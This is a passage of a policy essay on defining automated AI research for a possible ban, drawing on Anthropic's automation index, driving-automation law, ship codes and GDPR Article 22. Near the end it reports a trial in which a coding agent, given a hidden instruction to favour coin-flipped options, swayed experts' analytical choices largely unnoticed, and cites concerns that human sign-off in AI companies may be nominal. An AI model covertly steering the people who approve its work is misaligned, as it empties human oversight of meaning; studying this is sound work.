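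The shares also do not measure skill. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* notes that they describe the AI's role in Anthropic's own work and do not compare it with human researchers. That suits an automation test, but a rise in the index could mean that Claude has become better or that staff have become more willing to let it work alone.

### Can a model grade its own work?

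Anthropic could have surveyed its staff instead. It had relied on a similar survey, about staff's use of models, in the part of an earlier risk report that dealt with automated research. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part in May 2026 and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers using the AI tools of the time took 19% longer over their tasks but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

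Using a model as judge avoids some of this. It can apply one rubric to 15,000 tasks, which no group of busy engineers would do, and it has no memory of how the work felt. But Claude did much of the work, investigated it, and judged it. Although the judge is a separate copy, it is not an independent rater, because two copies are likely to misread the same record in the same way. If the investigating copy overlooks that an engineer rewrote half the code, the judge won't have that information.

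According to Park, outsiders would need a common method for all companies, and tests of the judge by a third party or another company's model, to check the index. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It expects the figures to change if companies coordinate to slow development. IT之家 reports that the company regards the measures as prototypes.

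### How often do raters agree?

According to press reports, the judge and a member of Anthropic's staff gave a task exactly the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members gave the same level only 35% of the time. The estimates below are no more reliable than these second-hand figures.

Raw agreement flatters a scale when most cases fall in one or two levels, because raters will often match by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

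κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than if they had assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. A popular rule of thumb, which the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, calls a kappa of 0 to 0.2 "slight", 0.21 to 0.4 "fair" and above 0.8 "almost perfect".

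The published shares allow a rough estimate of how often two raters would agree by chance. If exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and the other 10% is all at AL2, two raters who assigned levels at random in the proportions Anthropic reported would both choose AL4 for 0.26 × 0.26 of the tasks, AL3 for 0.64 × 0.64 and AL2 for 0.10 × 0.10. These add up to 0.49, so the raters would agree on about half the tasks. If 95% of the work was at AL3 or above, they would agree on about 55%.

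On these assumptions, the 59% agreement between judge and staff gives a kappa between 0.1 and 0.2. A judge that answered "AL3" every time would match a rater who followed the published shares on 64% of tasks, which is more often than Claude did. The 97% figure is also barely above chance. Two raters who picked levels at random according to the published shares would land within one level of each other about 95% of the time, because they would differ by two levels only when one chose AL2 and the other AL4.

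Pairs of Anthropic's engineers agreed 35% of the time. If chance agreement were 49%, their kappa would be about −0.27, meaning that they agreed much less often than people choosing blindly. That is very unlikely, so the 49% assumption must be wrong for them, probably because they spread their ratings more evenly over the levels than the judge did. But even if they used all six levels equally, which gives the lowest possible chance agreement for two raters from the same pool (one in six, or 17%), their kappa would be only 0.22.

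The two agreement rates are also hard to reconcile. If staff ratings of a task were independent, and each staff member picked the judge's level 59% of the time, the level above it 19% and the level below it 19%, two staff members would pick the same level at least 42% of the time (0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19²). The reported rate is lower, at 35%. The comparisons may have used different tasks or different people, or the samples may have been small. The staff member whose rating Anthropic compared with the judge's may also have done the work, while the second member of a staff pair may have known much less about it.

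A table of paired ratings would settle most of this by showing how many tasks received each combination of levels, such as AL3 from one rater and AL4 from the other. Without it, nobody can calculate the true kappa, identify which boundary causes the disagreement, or tell whether staff rate higher or lower than the judge on average. The number of tasks and raters also matters, because an agreement rate of 35% from 40 pairs of ratings could easily have been 20% or 50% with a different 40.

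### A line at AL4

Disagreement between raters matters for a ban only when they put a task on opposite sides of the line where the ban begins. If that line is AL4, a task that one inspector rates AL2 and another rates AL3 is legal either way. The published figures give only a wide range for how often raters would disagree about legality. The judge and staff disagreed on 41% of tasks, and anywhere from none to all of those disagreements could cross the line.

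As a middle case, suppose the judge and staff disagree equally often about tasks at every level, and that staff move every disputed AL4 task down to AL3 and split disputed AL3 tasks evenly between AL2 and AL4. Of 100 tasks, the judge puts 26 at AL4. Staff would agree on about 15 of these and lower the other 11, and they would raise about 13 of the judge's AL3 tasks to AL4. The judge and staff would then disagree about the legality of 24 tasks, nearly as many as the judge thinks are illegal. Two staff members, who match only 35% of the time, would disagree about the legality of about 38 tasks under the same assumptions. So would two raters who each chose 26% of tasks at random to put above the line.

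The judge and staff agree much more closely on totals than on individual tasks. In the example, the judge counts 26 tasks above the line and staff count 28, because staff move nearly as many tasks below the line as above it. An index can therefore be a decent measure of a company and a poor way to classify any one task. The rise from under 1% to 26% is also hard to explain by noise. If the same judge rated both months, it was not assigning AL4 at random, because random errors alone would have put more than 1% of February's tasks there. The judge could have overrated Claude in both months, but Claude probably did take on much more of the work between them.

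A criminal statute, however, applies to individual tasks. An engineer needs to know before starting a job whether it will count as AL3 or AL4, and the engineer's own colleagues apparently cannot predict each other's answers. In *Connally*, the Supreme Court worried about disagreement among ordinary people. These raters are specialists at the same company who face no criminal charge, and they still disagree. Opposing experts at a trial would agree even less.

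Averaging the scores of more raters can make them more reliable. If one rater's reliability is 0.2, the standard Spearman–Brown formula for combining ratings implies that an average over 16 raters would reach 0.8. For Anthropic's July sample, that would take 240,000 ratings, which is impractical for people but quite feasible for models. A panel helps a court more than an engineer, who cannot convene 16 raters before asking an agent to fix a bug. A panel also cannot make up for an unclear rubric. If the raters disagree because "close direction" has no agreed meaning, averaging their answers produces a stable number for a question that each of them understood differently.

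Better instructions might improve agreement more. Essay markers agree more often after they have practised on the same sample scripts, and Epoch AI's full proposal already gives examples for each level. Replacing the rubric's adjectives with factual questions would help even more, because two inspectors with the same log would seldom disagree on questions such as "Did a person read the code before it ran?" or "Did a person choose the next experiment?" The rubric would then be a checklist and AL4 a label for a certain set of answers, so a drafter might not need the label.

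### Level and speed

Other people have used the index to make forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Such a trend can hold despite considerable disagreement between raters if the judge keeps rating in the same way. It is less reliable at the top of the scale, where AL4 and AL5 differ in how much a person still does, and where the index has had no confirmed cases for the judge or anyone else to practise on.

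The other way to measure automated research is by how much faster it goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this measure, with unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck to a further increase in pace.

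Combined with the index, this estimate suggests that a ban starting at AL4 would miss much of the acceleration from AI. Suppose the shares correspond to the time people would otherwise have spent on the work, and the 26% at AL4 now takes them no time. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. If research is really going twice as fast and AI is responsible for most of the gain, AI alone makes it at least 1.5 times as fast. Much of the acceleration would then have to come from work at AL3 and below, where people still make the decisions.

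The comparison is crude because capabilities also depend on computing power, METR's range is wide enough to include a much smaller effect, and AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Still, it supports METR's objection in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A legislature worried mainly about how much time people have to react might find that much of the danger had arrived at levels of automation below its threshold.

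Others cannot fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. An inspector would need that evidence to test whether AL4 was the right place for a line, and a defendant would need it to show that it was not.

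## What happened when driving law relied on automation levels?

No legislature has yet written Epoch AI's levels into a statute, but some American states have used the driving levels in law for about a decade. Nevada's statute cites SAE's standard and defines an autonomous vehicle as one with a system designed to work at Level 3, 4 or 5. Texas borrowed SAE's concepts in 2017 but not its numbered levels. Its definition covers a system that can do the whole driving task, and cope with its own failures, without a person intervening or supervising. A Level 3 car, which needs somebody ready to take over, therefore fits the Nevada definition but not the Texas one.

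California has the most detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for autonomous vehicles under a 2012 statute. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the current rules, which define a vehicle as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. The rules cite the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard, so the September 2026 edition changes nothing in California until the DMV amends its rules. If the rules didn't specify an edition, SAE, a private engineering body, could change which vehicles they cover by rewording its standard.

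The maker of a Level 2 feature needs no autonomous-vehicle permit. Above Level 2, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

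Level 2 features have a lighter rule. Section 24011.5 of California's Vehicle Code, which CalBike's *A bike-first standard for “self-driving” claims* summarises, forbids companies to name or market them in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car can drive itself. Chinese authorities use levels for permits too. Lambert (2026) reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen's Chinese group obtained a permit in October 2026 to test Level 3 cars in Hefei.

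UN Regulation 157, an international rule for approving car models, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver stops watching the road, at first only up to 60 km/h and now up to 130. Engineers call these Level 3 systems, but the regulation specifies their behaviour in detail and does not depend on the label. The car must keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as a head movement or a touch on the controls. When it needs the driver back, it issues a transition demand. The regulation, as quoted by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, defines this as a "logical and intuitive procedure" for handing over the driving. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then stops. A recorder stores the time of each demand, so an investigator can establish who was supposed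 to be driving without deciding the car's level.

National law still has to release the driver from the duty to watch the road. Germany did this in 2017 by amending its Road Traffic Act. The change lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while an automated driving system is running, provided they stay alert enough to take over.

### Tesla's Level 2 label

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of drivers an early version of a feature that could steer through city streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". California's rules have long distinguished driving from helping a driver, and a draft from California DMV (2016) already excluded systems that assist a driver but cannot drive the vehicle themselves. The feature's level therefore determined whether Tesla needed a permit.

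Tesla told the DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" software did not make cars autonomous. Its November 2020 letter, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In a December letter, which The Deep Dive quotes at greater length, Tesla said it did not expect changes that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system, so even the final release would be at Level 2.

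Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was meanwhile predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. DMV officials raised this in a call with Tesla that March, and California DMV (2021) released their notes. CJ Moore of Tesla told them that the prediction did not match engineering reality. Moving to a higher level would require about one driver intervention per one or two million miles. By then the trial had 824 cars, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla, and the trial cars had covered about 153,000 miles in total. In April the DMV wrote to confirm its understanding that Tesla would seek the right permits if it developed anything at Level 3 or above.

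DMV officials watched several demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before concluding that the system was at Level 2, according to a letter from the department's director, Steve Gordon, quoted in TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. Gordon added that the department would require permits if the feature's capabilities ever met the state's definition.

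William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that the classification was wrong. SAE assigns levels by design intent, and Tesla described Full Self-Driving as designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman compared this phrase by phrase with SAE's definition of Level 4 and found that it matched. Under SAE's rule for prototypes, a supervising driver does not lower the level, so the customers were in effect test drivers for an unfinished Level 4 car. If Tesla expected them to take over in an emergency, the level would drop only to 3, which was still regulated.

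Widen and Koopman complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* that only Tesla's own classification of the feature kept it out of California's rules for autonomous vehicles. Those rules allowed only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to test the vehicles, and a designee drives the manufacturer's car. Tesla's customers were driving their own cars, so on Widen and Koopman's reading they could not count as testers, and Tesla was deploying autonomous vehicles without the required permit.

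Widen and Koopman's argument relied on design intent, though it is often taken as an attack on it. They objected to the DMV accepting Tesla's account of its intent when Tesla had told its customers something else. Tesla's letters to the DMV described the software's current abilities and what the company expected of a final release, while its sales material described a car that would eventually drive itself. Widen and Koopman pointed out that Tesla could hardly defend both accounts, because if it denied that it meant to build a Level 3 or 4 system, the name "Full Self-Driving" misled the people who paid for it.

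Tesla still had a good case. Its software clearly needed an attentive driver, and the company told drivers to supervise. A legal commentary on Robohub called the feature's name very misleading but partly agreed that it worked as a driver-assistance system. SAE also considers a maker's instructions to users, and under Tesla's instructions the driver had a Level 2 role.

Much of Tesla's evidence, however, concerned how well its system drove, which SAE's levels don't measure. This evidence included a list of hazards the software could not handle and a target of a million miles between interventions. The DMV's demonstrations had the same weakness. The level was 2 or 4 depending on whether the DMV was grading the software in the cars that month or the product it was supposed to become. SAE's definitions don't settle which to grade when a company updates its cars over the air and may never declare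 the product finished.

### What California did about it

In those years, the DMV challenged Tesla's advertising but never reclassified the feature. In December 2025, the California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted an administrative law judge's conclusion that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016.

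The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave the company 60 days to fix its marketing. On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would avoid suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to make clear that a driver must supervise. The decision did not change the feature's Level 2 classification, which the new name fits better than the old one did.

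The classification rule changed two months later. In proposing the new definition, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explained that the agency wanted to be able to use any relevant information to decide whether a car's features meet Levels 3 to 5. The DMV later added examples, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists as demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators, and media sources. The DMV can therefore cite a maker's advertisements, or customers' videos in the news, against the maker's own label.

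Under California's wording, a vehicle is autonomous if it is capable of Level 3 operation or if its maker designed it with that goal. This also departs from SAE's method, which deliberately leaves capability out. A company could no longer rely entirely on its intentions if its system became good enough to drive unsupervised. California will have to work out how to prove that a system is capable of Level 3 operation.

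According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026), Full Self-Driving was still a Level 2 feature, and the person behind the wheel was legally responsible at all times. Its level had not changed in the nearly six years since its first release, even though some owners now used it for almost all of their driving.

### The British test

Britain chose not to adopt the SAE levels. The government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent law reform advisers, to propose rules for automated vehicles. They held three consultations, received 404 written responses and reported in January 2022. They used SAE terms, including "operational design domain" and "dynamic driving task", but did not use the level numbers as the legal test.

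The Law Commissions needed to settle when the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for how the car drives. Under their scheme, according to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, responsibility then passes to the company that obtained approval for the feature, and regulators can punish the company if things go wrong. Respondents to the consultations kept asking for one clear boundary between technology that helps a driver and technology that replaces one, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) devotes a chapter to that distinction. A six-grade scale has five boundaries, and none was drawn to mark where legal responsibility shifts.

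Drawing the legal line at the nearest SAE boundary, between Levels 2 and 3, would also have left some of the duty with the person, who at Level 3 must still react to a burst tyre. The commissions wanted a feature to count as self-driving only if it could drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring the road, the vehicle or its driving. Under that test, a car that relied on its occupant to notice a burst tyre would fail even if its maker had correctly labelled it Level 3. The occupant, whom the commissions called the user-in-charge, might still have to take over after a transition demand.

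The commissions also wanted a regulator to make the decision. They were writing rules for products that barely existed, so they deliberately gave regulators more discretion than they would have for a mature industry.

Parliament adopted most of this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which does not use automation levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed it with a feature that lets it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The government must also publish safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

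Britain and California both consider a vehicle's design and capability, but Britain requires both and California requires only one. The difference fits what the label does in each place. In California, it brings obligations that a company might want to avoid, and a broad definition makes that harder. In Britain, it means the user is no longer answerable for the driving, so a narrow definition protects the public from companies that claim the label too early. A ban on automated research would be like the Californian case, because every laboratory would want to be outside the definition.

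The British scheme would not have ended the Tesla dispute by itself either. A company has to apply for approval, so one that is content to sell driver assistance can leave the driver responsible and never apply. The Act addresses that gap mainly by restricting marketing that could mislead people about what a car can do.

Nobody has yet tested the British approach in a dispute of this kind. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the full approval scheme is still unfinished.

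### Four degrees for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, started with its own scale, which has four degrees of autonomy, according to gCaptain. At the first degree, the crew has automated decision support. At the second, people control the ship remotely with seafarers on board, and at the third they still control it remotely but nobody is on board. At the fourth, the ship's own systems determine what it does.

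The scale combines where the people are with how much the machine does. A ship steered from shore by video link is at the third degree even if it has very little automation. IACS (2022), the association of classification societies that set technical standards for ships, asked the IMO to re-evaluate the degrees and concentrate on the functions a system performs. The labels also caused trouble in paperwork. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (May 2026), the insurer West P&I urged shipowners to take care when declaring a degree, and advised that most conventionally operated ships should enter "Not applicable".

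That month the IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships, voluntary for now, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Accounts differ on whether the code kept the degrees of autonomy. gCaptain's article describes it as covering all four, while Shipping Australia (2026) contrasts its treatment of each function with the IMO's "earlier autonomy-degree model". The second account is more convincing, because Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found that the definition in an advanced draft depends on whether a ship's systems were designed, and proved, to work without human help.

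Defining autonomy by function did not settle how much human involvement autonomy allows. Friedman points out that the draft also requires human oversight and control, which seems to contradict its definition of an autonomous ship, and that the draft acknowledges this conflict without resolving it. The IMO has some time to resolve it, since a mandatory version would come into force in 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*.

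### From the road to the laboratory

The problem of companies assigning their own automation levels would carry over to research almost unchanged. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, observes that car makers can have a strong incentive to confuse supervised driving with driverless operation. Customers want driverless cars, but regulators ask fewer questions about supervised ones. An AI company may likewise tell investors that its agents run research projects by themselves and tell an inspector that its engineers direct the agents closely. California's new rule suggests a remedy, which is to treat the company's announcements as evidence.

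A driving system can also improve and take over more of the driving while staying at Level 2, as long as its maker keeps telling the driver to supervise. A ban that began at AL4 would similarly give laboratories a strong reason to perfect AL3, with an engineer who formally directs each step but has less and less to do.

Logs of how often people take over from an automated system can mislead, as California found. The state used to make companies report every time a test driver switched off the automation. The DMV dropped that requirement in 2026 because drivers often take over for routine reasons, and it now asks only for takeovers that follow a system failure. Anthropic's record of how often staff correct or take over from Claude has the same defect as the old requirement. The new one depends on recognizing a failure, which is easier when a sensor stops working than when an experiment produces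 a false result.

Car regulators have advantages that research inspectors would lack. They can use type approval, in which an authority tests samples of a car model and checks that the factory will keep building it the same way. Software updates already strain this system, so the UN has a separate regulation for them. A laboratory has no finished product to test, since its engineers can change an agent's instructions and permissions between one experiment and the next. The task of driving also changes little from year to year, and California's rules can list its parts, from steering to signalling. A list of research tasks could be out of date before a legislature voted on it.

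What helped most in driving law was that the cars were on public roads, where outsiders could see how they behaved. Widen and Koopman worked from a company's published statements and from videos its customers had posted, and federal investigators were examining 17 injuries and one death from crashes involving emergency vehicles. Outsiders could dispute the automation label and count the harm at the same time. AI research agents run on private computers, and the people best placed to contradict a company's description of them are its own employees.

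Driving regulators could also take their time. Tesla's first letters to the DMV date from late 2020, and the rule that lets the department look beyond a maker's label came in April 2026. A delay of over five years would matter much more in AI research, where Anthropic's AL4 share jumped within six months.

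## How do laws on "solely automated" decisions judge how much human involvement counts?

Britain's test for self-driving cars depends on whether anyone is monitoring the vehicle, and European data protection law has applied a similar test to decisions about people since 2018. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

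A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If "solely" were read literally, a bank could get around the law by letting software reject applicants and paying a clerk to click "confirm". Under joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Whoever reviews a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and has to consider all the relevant data. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths,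 adds that the review should be timely.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review at Uber was meaningful in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and it argued that members of a specialist team had to agree to each deactivation. The judges found that the team's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualified its members to decide. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the team's approval would have put the system at Level 5 however little the team did.

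### The score that counted as a decision

The EU's highest court then went further and examined what came before the final human decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

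After Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The resulting judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA had a reasonable argument that the bank made the decision, since bank staff could in principle have lent OQ the money despite the score. But the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

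The CJEU found that all three of Article 22's conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. That decision easily counted as based solely on automated processing, because no person took part in the scoring. It also affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The score was therefore an automated decision in its own right.

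The judges started with the score, which was produced without human involvement. They then had to determine only how much depended on it, so they did not need to work out what the bank's staff had contributed.

The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The Court saw this as a way around Article 22. It also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the Court left the German judges to determine whether German law provided one. *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a note on the case by the lawyer Boardman, concludes that credit agencies have to comply with Article 22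 as well as lenders.

Research done with agents often has the same structure. Suppose an agent generates 200 possible experiments, ranks them and shows a researcher the top five, and the researcher picks one. The agent had already eliminated 195 experiments that no person saw. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking is itself a decision if the researcher relies on it strongly enough. That reasoning addresses a weakness of the stage model, which is that a fully automated analysis could shape a decision that a person formally made.

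The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that follows the score in almost every case is an easy example, but one that follows it 60% of the time is harder to classify. The test also makes the legal status of a calculation depend on what somebody else does with it. That was awkward for SCHUFA, which could not see how its customers used its scores. A laboratory would have less difficulty because it both produces the calculation and acts on it, so it would have the logs of both steps.

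### British and Californian versions

Lawmakers elsewhere have since tried to specify what a person has to contribute. The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, with effect from 5 February 2026. California's privacy agency finalised its regulations in September 2025, and companies have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

| Law | When a decision counts as automated | What the person has to contribute | What follows |
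|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It rests "solely" on automated processing, which can include a score that others draw on strongly | A review by someone who can change the result and considers all the relevant data, according to the guidelines | A prohibition with three exceptions |
| UK | There is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it | Undefined, but the extent of profiling is relevant | Generally allowed with safeguards, and restricted if it uses sensitive data |
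| California | Technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | Knowing how to interpret the output, analysing it together with other relevant information, and having authority to change the decision | Notices, explanations and, in many cases, a right to opt out |

The British wording puts the regulators' view of token involvement into law, but the Act also weakened the consequences of a decision counting as solely automated. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would keep the old right only for decisions that use "special category" data, such as health records.

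Ministers can also make regulations that list cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) gives them the same power in the parallel rules for law enforcement. Similar lists could help anyone drafting a ban on automated research, because researchers could compare a planned workflow with published examples before starting.

Between March and May 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, consulted on draft guidance that defines "decision" broadly. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making* (2026), the term would include any conclusion, reached after analysis, that may "influence actions taken". Many steps in a chain of research tasks would fit that definition. But Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* notes that it excludes systems that only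 apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type.

That exclusion could partly separate hyperparameter search from autoresearch, although most of the automation scales group the two together. A program that tries every setting on a researcher's list only applies the researcher's rule, but an optimiser that chooses its own settings within a range would be harder to classify.

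Many companies seem not to know that the British rules already cover them. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications may feel fully in charge, even though the software has rejected the other 480. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. People can therefore disagree about whether the test applies to them, even though it has no levels for raters to disagree about.

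California has the most concrete definition of human involvement, and an inspector could turn its three conditions into interview questions. An earlier draft of the regulations also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, which is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. The agency removed that phrase in 2025, so a Californian bank whose staff properly reviewed each application could rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rule.

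The EU may loosen Article 22 as well. In its digital omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of cases in which companies may automate a decision. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would make full automation easier to justify but would not change how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article.

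### How much do people add?

All these rules rest on the assumption that a competent person with the authority to change a result will sometimes do so. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial that tested this assumption on work much like AI research. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The data described a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and each participant had to recommend whether to expand or end the service.

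*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis in which participants made four choices, each with two defensible options. They chose whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, whether to assess all the farms or only the enrolled ones, and whether to weight the results by farm or by production. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

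Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. A coin flip set that option, so anyone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. The 86% therefore means that the coin determined about 72% of the choices (72 + 28 ÷ 2 = 86). According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), people who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. More experienced participants were not reliably better at resisting the agent's influence.

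Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, cites the 86% figure as a warning about human approval of major decisions in AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that formal authorization may not guarantee a human decision. That conclusion is plausible, but the figure comes from the trial's analytical choices, not its final recommendation, which is the closest thing to an authorization. The agent's lean moved people's final recommendations by only 17 percentage points. This effect was not statistically significant, although a trial with 50 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

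The participants' final decision was less independent than this suggests. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent influenced the outcome mainly through the earlier choices about what to measure and how. As in the SCHUFA case, the person who signed had real authority, but much of the result was already settled.

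The trial has clear limits. Herdagdelen and colleagues instructed the agent to take sides, used a single task with synthetic data, and registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and some participants were probably persuaded by a good argument.

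KIberblick reports that even without instructions, the agent showed preferences, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred researchers at one company use the same model, they may all sign decisions that reflect those preferences.

Older studies suggest that expertise does not remove this kind of influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued houses after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, though the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

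In the 2026 trial, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They had no reason to lie, so a court could not learn much by asking a researcher under oath who had made a decision.

Better human involvement does not necessarily mean better work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The AI-assisted analyses took a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. A rule that made researchers work more independently would sacrifice some quality and speed, so it makes sense only if the aim is to keep people in control of the research.

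### Three hundred approvals a day

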